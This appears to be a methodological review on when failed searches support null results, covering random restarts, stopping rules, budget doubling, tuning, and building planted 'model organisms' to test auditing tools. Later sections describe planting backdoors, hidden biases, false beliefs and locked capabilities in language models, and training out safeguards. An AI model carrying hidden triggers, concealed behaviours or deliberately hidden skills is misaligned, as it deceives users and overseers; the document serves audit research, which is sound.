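Fifty runs from random starting points can all end at the same solution even when others exist. Experimenters often take such agreement as reassurance that there is no other solution. Nehzati and Cussen (2026), in *Inference From Random Restarts*, work out how strongly it supports that conclusion.

The size of a solution's basin, s, is the probability that a random starting point leads to that solution. The chance that n independent runs all reach it is s^n. If every value of s between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that s is below some value c after n such runs is c^(n+1). After 100 runs that all reach the same solution, the basin has a 99.4% probability of covering at least 95% of the starting distribution, but only a 64% probability of covering at least 99%. The probability that s is below any fixed c shrinks exponentially with n,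 so a few hundred identical results are strong evidence that one basin dominates.

Uniqueness is much harder to establish, because a second solution can have a basin so small that no run has landed in it. Nehzati and Cussen give the case s = 1, where every start leads to the same solution, its own prior probability and spread the rest evenly over smaller values of s. Getting n identical results is certain if the solution is unique and has an average probability of 1/(n + 1) if it is not, so it multiplies the odds of uniqueness by n + 1. After 100 identical runs, a prior probability of 50% rises to 99%, but a prior of 1% rises to only 50.5%, and it takes 1,000 runs to raise it to 91%.

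The answer also depends on how unequal the basins tend to be. In a second model, Nehzati and Cussen treat the number of solutions as unknown and describe the spread of basin sizes with a parameter α. When α is small, one basin usually dominates. The remaining doubt about uniqueness shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/2). With α = 0.1 and a prior probability of one half, their bounds place the probability of a unique solution between 68% and 93% even after 10,000 runs that all reach the same solution. Doubt remains because one would also expect the runs to agree if a second solution had a tiny basin.

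The paper's examples come from economics, where researchers compute market equilibria by iteration. In 1994, Pakes and McGuire started their algorithm from several points, always reached the same equilibrium, and concluded that multiple equilibria did not seem to be a problem. In 2010, Besanko and colleagues found up to nine equilibria in a closely related model. They also proved that the Pakes–McGuire algorithm can systematically fail to reach some equilibria, which no number of restarts would have found.

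In a search for a known kind of target, runs that agree on some other solution still count as failures. Fifty runs that all end at the same wrong answer give the same 5.8% bound on p as 50 that all end at different ones. But when the runs agree, more runs of the same kind will probably end in the same place, so the experimenter should change the starting points or examine the objective.

### What the best run represents

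When runs disagree, experimenters usually keep the best one and treat it as the optimum. Chen (2018), in *Statistical Inference with Local Optima*, examines what this procedure estimates. Suppose a random start has probability 0.02 of landing in the best solution's basin, and 0.10 of landing in the basin of any of the three best. The best of 50 runs is then one of those three solutions with probability 1 − 0.90^50, or 99.5%, but the very best with probability only 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

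Error bars do not account for the chance that every run missed the best basin. Chen shows that the coverage of a standard confidence interval around the best solution found can fall by up to (1 − q)^M, where q is the size of the best solution's basin and M is the number of runs. In the example, an interval labelled 95% has a guaranteed coverage of only about 59%. Chen suggests allotting half of the 5% error to noise in the data and half to missing the best basin, which would take 183 runs with q = 0.02. The bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data, has the same weakness. Chen recommends starting each refit from the solution already found, but this keeps the refits near that solution, so the bootstrap measures only the noise around it.

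An interval keeps its coverage however few runs there are if it includes every parameter value whose likelihood is close enough to the best likelihood found. A poor best run makes this interval larger. However, the interval also includes regions around optima that no run has visited, and the experimenter cannot list those regions.

Chen separates five sources of uncertainty: noise in the estimate near each optimum, the number of starts, a starting distribution that depends on the data, basins that shift with the data, and the finite steps of a real optimiser. Adding restarts reduces only the uncertainty from the number of starts.

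Even unlimited restarts can find only solutions that are reachable from the starting distribution. Sikka, Ravuri and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload* for a swarm of small spacecraft that must turn and move a large object with as little fuel as possible. Each run starts from a random sequence of torques, adjusts it so that the object ends up in the right orientation, and then follows the gradient. As the number of restarts grows, the lowest objective value found converges with probability 1 to a limit, L. Each run has a positive probability p of coming within any given distance of L, and zero probability of going below it. The proof works like the formula above, since the chance that n runs all fail to come within that distance is (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero.

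L equals the global minimum only if runs have a positive chance of reaching that minimum. In the spacecraft problem they may not, because the adjustment step never turns the object the long way round, even though that is a permitted solution. When each spacecraft can push only within a cone of less than about 2.5° on either side of its axis, the adjustment can fail for every random start in some scenarios. A trigger search that starts from random ten-token phrases and only swaps tokens has the same limit, since it can never produce a trigger that needs twelve tokens. After a million failed runs the bound on p would be tiny and correct, but it would not rule out a twelve-token trigger.

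### Estimating the basins that no run has found

When runs end at different solutions, their end points give information about the solutions not yet found. To use it, the experimenter first has to decide which end points count as the same solution. *Avoiding Redundant Restarts in Multimodal Global Optimization* (2024) computes the loss at up to ten points on the straight line between two end points, and assigns the end points to different basins if the loss at any of those points is higher than at both ends. This test can miss a narrow ridge that lies between the sampled points, and it can wrongly separate two end points in the same curved valley. There can also be a ridge between two neural networks that compute the same function but have their hidden units in a different order, so for neural networks it is better to compare the functions they compute.

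Suppose 50 runs end at eight different solutions, none of them the target. Four of the solutions come up 24, 12, 7 and 3 times, and the other four come up once each.

The first estimate comes from ecology. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) estimates the chance that, after N animals have been caught, the next one will belong to a new species. This chance is approximately n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. Good credits the idea to Alan Turing, and statisticians now call it the Good–Turing estimate. To see why it works, suppose that one of the N animals, chosen at random, was the last one caught. Its species was new at that moment only if no other animal in the sample belongs to it, which is true for n₁ of the N animals.

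With four solutions found once, the estimate is 4/50, so the unseen basins together cover about 8% of the starting distribution. Good notes that the approximation improves as n₁ grows, and here n₁ is only four. A count that averages four often comes out at two or six, so a share anywhere from 4% to 12% would be unsurprising.

The second estimate is Bayesian. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (1985), treat every possible number of minima as equally likely in advance and, for each number, every division of the starting region into basins as equally likely. After n runs that found w different minima, with n > w + 2, their results are:

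- expected number of minima: w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)
- expected share of starting points in unseen basins: w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1))
- probability that the runs have found every minimum: the product of (n − 1 − i) / (n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w

For n = 50 and w = 8, the expected number of minima is 392/40, or 9.8, so about two are missing. The unseen share is 72/2,450, or 2.9%. The probability that the search has found them all is 23%.

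The two estimates of the unseen share, 8% and 2.9%, differ because they use different information. The formulas of Boender and Rinnooy Kan depend only on n and w, so they would give the same answers if each of the eight solutions had come up about six times, whereas Good–Turing would then give zero. In this example, half of the solutions appeared only once, which suggests many small basins and makes the equal-likelihood assumption doubtful. Reporting only the lower figure would be misleading, so it is safer to report both and plan around the higher.

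Neither estimate is specific to the target, so the experimenter has to rely on the zero-success bound, which is 5.8% after 50 runs. A target with a basin of 2% would be consistent with all three numbers, and 50 runs would miss it 36% of the time.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan turn their estimates into stopping rules. The simplest stops when the expected number of minima rounds to the number already found, w, which happens once the number of runs, n, exceeds 2w² + 3w + 2. With eight minima found, that takes 155 runs. With one, it takes only eight, and the probability under the same model that another minimum exists is still 25%. A second rule stops when the unseen share falls below a chosen level. With eight minima found and a level of 1%, that takes 86 runs.

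Other rules weigh the harm of missing a minimum against the effort of another run. Boender and Rinnooy Kan tested four of these on seven standard functions with between two and ten minima, and found that the number of runs had to roughly double for each new minimum. On the function with ten minima, only the rule that penalised any miss at all kept the search going long enough, and it went on for twice as long as necessary. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (Lagaris and Tsoulos, 2007) proposes three alternatives, one of which estimates how much of the search region the runs have covered. *The Number of Random Restarts Required to Identify All Solutions* (Pasupathy, 2019) studies the harder case in which the experimenter can observe the functions only through a noisy simulation.

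### Choosing starting points on purpose

Random restarts mostly search the largest basins. If the target's basin is small, it makes sense to aim some runs elsewhere. *MSC-CMA-ES* (2026) describes an optimiser that does this automatically. It samples the loss at many points and groups them into likely basins, then works through the groups from smallest to largest, starting one run from the best sampled point in each. When a run finishes, the optimiser uses the five sampled points nearest its end point to determine which basin it reached. After two runs have reached the same basin, the optimiser starts no more there until the next cycle, when it regroups the points at a different scale.

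An experimenter can do something similar by varying the starting points by hand. In a trigger search, she might start different runs from random tokens, ordinary sentences and text that the suspect model produces unprompted, and vary the length of the phrase. In weight space, she can vary the scale of the initial weights. Starting from the opposite end of the problem sometimes works when other starts have failed, as it did for the attack that began with a heavily distorted image and worked back.

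Runs chosen like this are not independent draws from one distribution, so they should not be used in the formulas for p or in the Good–Turing estimate. The simplest solution is to run two batches. A random batch, with its distribution and size fixed in advance, provides the bound. A deliberate batch searches regions that the random one would rarely reach. Anything it finds is a valid result, but its failures do not lower the bound.

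She can also include the variety in the random batch by choosing the type of start at random for each run. Boender and Rinnooy Kan point out that their analysis works for any starting distribution, as long as basin sizes are measured under that distribution. With four equally likely types of start and 200 failures, p is below 1.5% for the mixture as a whole. For any one type it could be four times as high, about 6%, which is close to the limit that 50 runs of that type alone would have given.

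### Publishing every final loss

Reports of failed searches often give only the best loss, or a mean and standard deviation, which isn't enough to judge whether more runs would have helped. Suppose two searches of 50 runs both have a best loss of 0.42. In the first, 30 runs ended at 0.42 and none went lower, so the chance that another run would go lower is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. In the second, one run reached 0.42 and the others ended at 49 different values between 0.5 and 0.9, so the best value looks like luck. If final losses never tie, each of 100 independent runs is equally likely to be the best, so a second batch of 50 has an even chance of beating the first. This doesn't settle whether a second batch would be a better use of compute than longer runs.

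The full list also lets readers apply their own threshold for success, count the solutions found only once, and see whether the losses form groups that suggest separate basins. It should include each run's target quantity as well as its loss.

Crashed and diverging runs belong in the record too. Nehzati and Cussen treat failure to converge as a possible outcome, and Sikka and colleagues give a failed start an infinite cost. If 60 of 200 runs crash and the experimenter leaves them out, the remaining 140 failures give an upper bound of 2.1% on the success rate among runs that finish. That bound is valid, but unless the crashes are recorded, a reader cannot distinguish it from a bound on all launched runs, which would be 1.5%.

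## Doubling the budget

An experimenter whose runs have all failed can launch more runs, make each one longer, or give the search more data or better settings. The doubling rule comes from work on adversarial examples, where Carlini and colleagues advised anyone testing a defence to double the number of attack iterations and confirm that the success rate does not rise. They also recommended plotting the success rate against iterations until the curve levels off.

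They suggested doubling because no fixed number of iterations suits every case. On common image datasets, attacks with full access to the model generally converged in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. Attacks that could only query the model often took over 100,000 queries, and one attack with full access needed a million iterations. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied the same check to defences meant to stop people from training the safeguards out of language models. Resistance eroded in all 72 defended runs when training continued, although harmfulness stayed low for one defence on one model.

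### A budget ladder

One doubling compares two points. Running the search at budgets B, 2B and 4B gives a short curve, at a total cost of 7B if every run starts from scratch. The procedure is:

1. Fix the outcome measure and the examples used to compute it. In a trigger search, the outcome might be how often the best phrase found changes the model's answer. Record the loss as well.
2. Choose which part of the budget to double, and keep the rest the same.
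3. Decide how large an improvement counts as movement, and how many runs it takes to detect one.
4. Run all three budgets, even if the first two agree.
5. Plot the outcome against the logarithm of the budget, so that every doubling has the same width.

The threshold in step 3 should depend on the size of effect that matters. Suppose the experimenter sets it at a loss improvement of 0.05, and final losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04. With four runs at each budget, the 95% upper limit on the improvement from one budget to the next is 0.055 above the observed value, so she cannot rule out an improvement of 0.05 even if the two averages are identical. With 16 runs at each budget, the limit is 0.024 above the observed value.

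Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, shows how fixing a threshold in advance limits the conclusions a researcher can draw. Xin compared two ways of applying weight decay in language-model training and preregistered 0.002 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error) as the smallest difference of practical interest. The measured difference was 0.0026, with a 95% interval from 0.0018 to 0.0034. The interval excludes zero but extends below the threshold, so Xin called the advantage consistent rather than large. The result does not support calling the difference negligible either, because most of the interval lies above the threshold.

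Applying the threshold to the whole change from B to 4B, as well as to each doubling, helps detect slow improvement. A gain of 0.03 per doubling is below the 0.05 threshold at each step but adds up to 0.06 over two. The experimenter should also compare the curves for the loss and the target quantity. If the loss keeps falling while the target quantity stays flat, the larger search is finding solutions that score better on the objective but are no closer to the target, which suggests an objective failure.

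### What to double

| Doubled | The null result may change if |
|---|---|
| Steps per run | the runs stopped too early |
| Number of runs | the target's basin is small |
| Data | the sample contains too few examples of the target |
| Model size | the model had no room for the target |
| Tuning trials | the settings were poor |

A null result can persist after one of these doublings but not another. In the re-test described in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, extra steps no longer lowered the accuracy, but repeats did, and a different attack with only 20 steps per run then lowered it further.

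In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic showed that the amount of data can determine what a network learns. They trained toy networks to compress 10,000 features into as few as two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active in about one training example in a thousand. With few examples, the network memorised each one. It began to learn the features themselves at about 5,000 examples.

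Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same change, but at about 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. In further tests, he varied how rare the features were, and the networks learned them once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. A network trained on 500 examples would probably learn none of the features, however many steps it trained for.

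More data can also raise the error on new examples before lowering it. The team saw this pattern, called double descent, between the two regimes, and saw it again when they increased the model size. A worse result after one doubling is therefore not a reason to stop doubling.

The same study trained for 50,000 steps, computed each update on the full training set, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end. The team writes that all three choices seem important for the results. In some experiments they also trained with several seeds and kept the run with the lowest loss, to avoid local minima. With more than three hidden units, the results depended much less on the seed.

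Doubling each budget separately can miss a target that needs more data and more steps together. Doubling both takes about the same resources as doubling only the steps, provided that the extra data is free and the batch size does not change.

### Learning-rate schedules

Extending a run is harder than it sounds, because most schedules depend on the planned length. A common one follows half a cosine wave. At step t of a run planned for T steps, the learning rate is

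η(t) = ½ η_max (1 + cos(πt/T)),

which falls to zero at step T. If the experimenter continues the run at that rate, the extra steps do nothing, and she may conclude that doubling the budget makes no difference. Raising the rate again only partly solves this. According to Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, runs resumed after a cosine schedule has ended do worse than runs planned for the full length. The run at 2B should therefore start again from the beginning, with the schedule stretched to 2B.

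The opposite mistake is to run only the largest budget and read the losses for smaller budgets off its curve. Halfway through a run planned for 2T steps, the learning rate is still 50% of its peak, whereas a run planned for T steps would have finished its decay. The halfway loss is therefore too high, which exaggerates the benefit of doubling. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that performance was noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

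Hoffmann and colleagues thought this mistake had contributed to an influential result from 2020 on how to divide compute between model size and data. The earlier work recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result, in which the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.84, and then corrected the method one feature at a time. Counting the compute used by the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71, and a shorter warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) lowered it to 0.60. Matching the decay to each budget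 lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser for each model size brought it to 0.50, the value Hoffmann and colleagues had found, even with a constant learning rate. A mismatched decay does raise the loss, but it contributed little to the wrong conclusion.

A fixed-length warm-up also makes the smallest budget in a ladder look worse than it should. A 3,000-step warm-up takes up 75% of a 4,000-step run but only 19% of a 16,000-step run. Porian and colleagues avoided this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

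Building the ladder takes less training if a main run, or trunk, keeps the learning rate constant and a separate decay branch starts from it for each budget. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method. In its trial at 100,000 steps, a constant rate followed by a 20,000-step decay ended at a lower loss than a cosine schedule. If the decay takes up the last 20% of each run, the ladder needs a trunk of 3.2B and branches of 0.2B, 0.4B and 0.8B, for a total of 4.6B instead of 7B.

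Only the ends of the branches are comparable, because the constant learning rate keeps the loss on the trunk high. The three budgets also share a trunk, so if it is in the wrong basin, all three will probably miss the target, and the experimenter still needs several trunks from different seeds. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) adds that the best peak learning rate may depend on the planned budget, in which case no single trunk suits every branch.

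### One long run or two short ones

Let p(T) be the probability that a run finds the target within T steps. Two independent runs of T steps find it with probability 1 − (1 − p(T))², while one run of 2T steps finds it with probability p(2T). If p(T) = 0.10, the two short runs have a 19% chance, so the long run is better only if p(2T) is above 0.19.

The comparison has a simple interpretation. Let h be the chance that a run which has failed by step T succeeds by step 2T. Then

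p(2T) = p(T) + (1 − p(T))h,

and the probability for two short runs has the same form with p(T) in place of h:

1 − (1 − p(T))² = p(T) + (1 − p(T))p(T).

The long run is better exactly when h is greater than p(T), that is, when continuing a failed run is more likely to succeed than starting a new one.

Suppose 20 of 200 runs on a planted target succeed by step T, and another 45 succeed by 2T. Then p(T) is 10%, and h, the fraction of the remaining runs that succeed by 2T, is 45/180, or 25%. Since h is higher than p(T), one run of 2T steps is better than two runs of T steps. The estimate of p(2T) is 65/200, or 32.5%, while the chance that at least one of two independent runs of T steps succeeds is 19%. This calculation assumes a constant learning rate. If the rate decays, each length needs a separate set of runs with its own schedule.

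Restarting works better than running longer when early luck decides the outcome. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) describes an extreme case, an algorithm that has a 1% chance of finishing at once and otherwise runs forever. Stopping it after a second and trying again takes about 100 seconds on average, whereas a single run has a 99% chance of never finishing. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) reports a milder version in small neural networks trained on thyroid-disease data. At most points in training, the expected time left in an unfinished run was longer than the expected time for a new one. The best policy was to restart after 418 epochs, which gave an expected total of 547 epochs.

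Longer runs are better than more runs when a run needs a minimum number of steps to succeed. If no run can find the target in fewer than 1.5T steps, then p(T) is zero, and every run of length T will fail, however many she launches.

Both effects can occur in the same search. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write, test and revise programs to control a simulated steel-rolling mill. They used 52 runs of up to 30 iterations to compare ways of dividing a fixed total of iterations into runs. Runs of 10 to 20 iterations came close to the best division found in hindsight, while single-iteration runs fell clearly behind and very long runs also did worse. Reaching a score of 50, when the best program scored 55.5, took an expected 76 iterations with restarts every 19 iterations and 140 with restarts every 30.

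An experimenter who does not know the right run length can use a schedule that Luby and colleagues published in 1993. Its run lengths are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, multiplied by a chosen unit. A run twice as long follows every two runs of the same length. With a unit of 5 iterations, the first 15 runs are eight runs of 5, four of 10, two of 20 and one of 40. Each length takes up 40 of the 160 iterations, so a quarter of the total goes to whichever length is closest to the best. The number of different lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total, so the schedule is slower than the best fixed restart length by at most a logarithmic factor.

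In simulations based on their 52 runs, Siboni and colleagues found that the schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best fixed length when the unit was 5. With a unit of 1, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because so much of the budget went to single-iteration runs. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out that the schedule can also do worse than never restarting. If every run needs exactly 40 iterations to succeed, success takes 40 iterations without restarts but 160 under the schedule with a unit of 5.

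If every run in the schedule fails, we learn much more about short runs than about long ones. All 15 runs lasted at least 5 iterations, so the 95% upper bound on p(5) is 18%. Seven lasted at least 10, which gives a bound of 35% on p(10). Only one reached 40, so the bound on p(40) is 95%. The schedule is a good way to look for a target of unknown difficulty, but supporting a null result requires more runs at the longest length.

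### Unequal tuning

Experimenters leave tuning trials uneven more often than any other part of the budget. The effect is easiest to see in comparisons of new optimisers with a standard one called AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW, many of which their inventors had described as 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In a widely copied training recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, adjusting only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Once Wen and colleagues had tuned every method carefully, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

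They also tested one, two, four and eight times the standard amount of data for each model size. The optimiser Muon was consistently the best at the lower levels, but two others overtook it at the highest. Stopping at four times the standard amount would therefore have produced a different winner. The loss curves of different optimisers could also cross several times while the learning rate decayed, so comparing unfinished runs could give the wrong ranking.

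Xin's comparison isolates the effect of tuning. When both forms of weight decay used the same settings, the new form led by 0.035 bits per byte, and the older form would have needed 1.52 times as much compute to match it. When each form was tuned separately, the lead fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, or 1.03 times as much compute, so more than 90% of the original lead came from poor settings for the older form. The tuned gap grew as the models got larger, while the untuned gap shrank. These trends rest on three model sizes, and the two larger ones had a single seed per setting.

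The best settings also changed with model size. When Xin extrapolated them from the two smaller models to the largest, the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, and using them raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte. Experiments that increase model size therefore need new tuning at each size. Otherwise, a larger model may fail to improve only because its settings came from a smaller one.

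The number of trials needed depends on the method. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) gave AdamW and Muon 23 candidate settings each and calculated how much worse the result would be, on average, if the experimenter had tried only some of them.

| Candidates tried | AdamW: average shortfall | Muon: average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
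| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

When each optimiser gets a single trial, tuning alone gives Muon a disadvantage of about six percentage points. That is more than its advantage at full tuning on either of the two language models (3.25% and 4.46%). These figures cover only the settings in the pool, not what a wider search would have found.

The results also depended on the unit used to measure the budget. Muon did better on all four tasks when both optimisers processed the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on the two language tasks when both had the same training time, because the Muon code took much longer per step. Akhtar and colleagues tested small models with unoptimised code, so the ranking at equal training time may not hold elsewhere. But a claim that two searches had equal budgets is hard to interpret unless it gives the unit.

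For a null result, the planted search and the real one should be tuned equally. If the experimenter tries 40 settings until the search finds a planted target, and then runs it on the suspect model with only one of them, the recovery rate comes from a better-tuned search than the one that failed. She should either fix the settings on separate practice targets before both searches, or allow the same number of trials in each. There can be many settings, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine kinds that a fair AdamW baseline should tune, from the learning rate to numerical precision.

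### After two flat doublings

If the outcome stays the same as one part of the search budget rises from B to 2B to 4B, that is good evidence against slow, steady improvement, which would normally have shown up by then. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden jump, because training can make hidden progress during a plateau that ends abruptly.

Jumps can come many doublings later. In the grokking experiments on the SCAN task, the longest delay was about six doublings longer than the shortest. The attack mentioned earlier needed a million iterations, ten doublings beyond the 1,000 that usually sufficed. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 examples would have stopped just short of the size at which Henighan and colleagues' toy networks began to learn general features.

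Two flat doublings may be only weak evidence that the target is absent. As a rough example, suppose the experimenter gives the target an even chance of being present and thinks that, if it is present, the search is equally likely to find it during any of the next ten doublings. Two flat doublings rule out a fifth of those possibilities, so the probability that the target is present falls from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Completing all ten doublings would take a budget of 1,024B.

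The result is more informative if she knows roughly how large a budget such targets need, which she can measure by planting some. Otherwise, she can report only the range she tested. For example, she could report that 16 runs at each of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps, with the data, model size and tuning unchanged, ruled out an improvement of 0.05 or more.

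## Building a planted target that is a fair test

A planted target is a fair test of a search only if it is about as hard to find as the real target would be. If it is too easy to find, the experimenter will trust the search's null result too much. If it is too hard to find, or if the planting failed, she will underrate a search that works.

Building a fair plant takes seven steps:

1. Choose a target of the same kind as the one in the main search.
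2. Install it, preferably by more than one method.
3. Confirm that it is there, using a test that does not involve the search.
4. Match its strength and difficulty to those of the real target.
5. Prepare unplanted controls, which are matched models or datasets without the target.
6. Fix the recovery criterion, the rule for deciding that the search has found the plant.
7. Hide the answer from whoever tunes and runs the search.

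### What to plant

Experimenters mostly use six kinds of plant:

- A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger.
- A hidden behaviour is a tendency, such as inventing citations, that a model shows only in certain situations.
- A false fact is an untrue claim that the model treats as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F.
- A locked capability is a skill that the model has but uses only under some condition, such as when the prompt contains a password.
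- A planted feature is a known pattern in the data or activations, which a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into candidate features) should recover.
- A planted puzzle solution is an answer that the experimenter builds into a problem, so that at least one solution certainly exists.

Researchers call a language model with a deliberately trained behaviour a *model organism*.

The planted target has to suit the claim the experimenter hopes to make. The backdoor scanner's detection rate is weak evidence about subtler backdoors, because every planted model in its test wrote the same sentence when triggered. The target must also be able to expose the search's limits. For example, if a search never tries triggers longer than ten tokens, a planted ten-token trigger will not reveal that limit.

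### Checking that the plant is there

A model trained to behave in a certain way may not do so. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) needed planted models to test the new auditing method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They considered 13 models from AuditBench, a public collection of language models with hidden behaviours, and preregistered two requirements. A model had to show its documented behaviour on more than 50% of prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

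Only seven of the 13 models passed. One that passed invents references when users ask for sources on AI safety. Those that failed include a model meant to flatter users and one meant to favour Russian interests in policy analysis. A model could fail because it rarely showed the behaviour or because the original model already behaved similarly. Other prompts might have brought out some of the missing behaviours, so a failure does not prove that the training had no effect. But if the six behaviours were too weak to find, a search that found all the others would look mediocre, with a score of seven out of 13, or 54%.

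To meet the second requirement, a planted model must also be tested on enough prompts. Suppose it shows its behaviour on 60% of prompts and the original model does so on 35%. With 100 prompts for each model, the lower limit on the 25-point difference is about 12 points, and the planted model fails. With 1,000 each, the limit rises to about 21 points and it passes.

A model should show a planted behaviour much more often when the trigger is present than when it is absent. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, therefore also test each planted behaviour on a second set of prompts with the trigger removed. They trained models to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. For the age bias, they tried 12 combinations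 of learning rate and training length with their preferred method, and only two met their thresholds. Averaged over the 12, the models chose aggressive treatment for 63% of the young patients and 34% of the others. The second figure should not be zero, because aggressive treatment was medically correct for some of those patients, but many of the models had not tied the behaviour closely enough to the patient's age.

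Planted facts need deeper checks, because a model can repeat a claim without using it anywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper checked whether the model used a fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. Instructions in the prompt often changed the model's answers on related tasks, but the model tended to abandon the claim when challenged. Direct edits to the weights did poorly on all three checks. Fine-tuning on thousands of synthetic documents that treated the fact as true often passed all three.

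Even the synthetic documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a search for false beliefs missed this one, the reason might be that the belief was not fully planted, rather than a flaw in the search.

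For a locked capability, the experimenter has to show that the locked model still has the skill. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tests models meant to hide their ability to find difficult vulnerabilities while still finding easy ones. Many underperformed selectively, as intended, but none fully passed a test of whether they could still describe the difficult vulnerabilities accurately. This was partly because the judge was strict and partly because even the original model could not find those vulnerabilities reliably. Experimenters should therefore measure the skill before locking it, since a search may otherwise fail because the model never had the skill.

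### The same behaviour, planted seven ways

Two planted targets can show a behaviour equally often and still differ greatly in how easy they are to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 61 models, built on two base models of about a billion parameters each. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters.

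The team used seven training methods. Six of them fine-tune a finished model, using one of three kinds of data:

- example conversations that show the quirk
- synthetic documents, such as news articles, that reflect it
- pairs of answers, from which the model learns to prefer the one with the quirk (a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO)

The team used each kind both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they repeated the preference-pair stage of the base model's original training and put the quirk into less than 2.5% of the data. This *integrated* method is the closest to how a model might pick up a quirk during normal development.

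A stronger quirk is probably easier to find, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In tests on 435 new prompts, nearly all the models had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the integrated model with the same quirk. Typical rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 76% for submarines. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the models showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average.

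The team also checked whether another language model could guess the quirk from ordinary answers. It did moderately well on the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the team left those out of the main results. In the remaining models, the quirk was hard to detect without examining the models' internals.

They then tried to find the quirks with four tools that read a model's activations. One of these, the logit lens, converts activations into probabilities for the next word. The team applied it to the difference between each planted model's activations and those of its original, and added up the probability of words related to the quirk. The results for five submarine models built on the same base were:

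| Training method | Prompts on which the model mentioned submarines | Score at the second-to-last layer | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentioned submarines most often has the lowest score. One layer earlier, the model that scored highest at the last layer scores lowest. A researcher who built one plant and looked at one layer could have concluded that the logit lens works well or that it barely works, depending on which plant and layer they chose.

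Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% in the integrated ones. The integrated method gave the lowest or second-lowest score in essentially every comparison that used the oracle or steering (adding the activation difference back in while the model writes). Otherwise, the ranking of the methods varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

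When the team retrained the submarine models on conversations and preference pairs written entirely by a language model, the quirk was generally harder to read, although the models showed it about as often. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably does not explain the gaps between methods. However, the team tested shuffling only on the cake models, whose quirk was already hard to find.

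Integrated training requires substantial resources and access to the original training data. The team found a less demanding way to make a plant that is hard to identify: they had a planted model answer prompts, then trained a clean model, built on the other base, on those answers. With the activation oracle, the investigator identified the quirk in these *distilled* models only 16.3% of the time, and 5.6% of the time when the first model had learned the quirk from preference pairs. The team suggests that ordinary plants may be easy to read partly because their training data, which the second model never sees, is written in an unnatural style.

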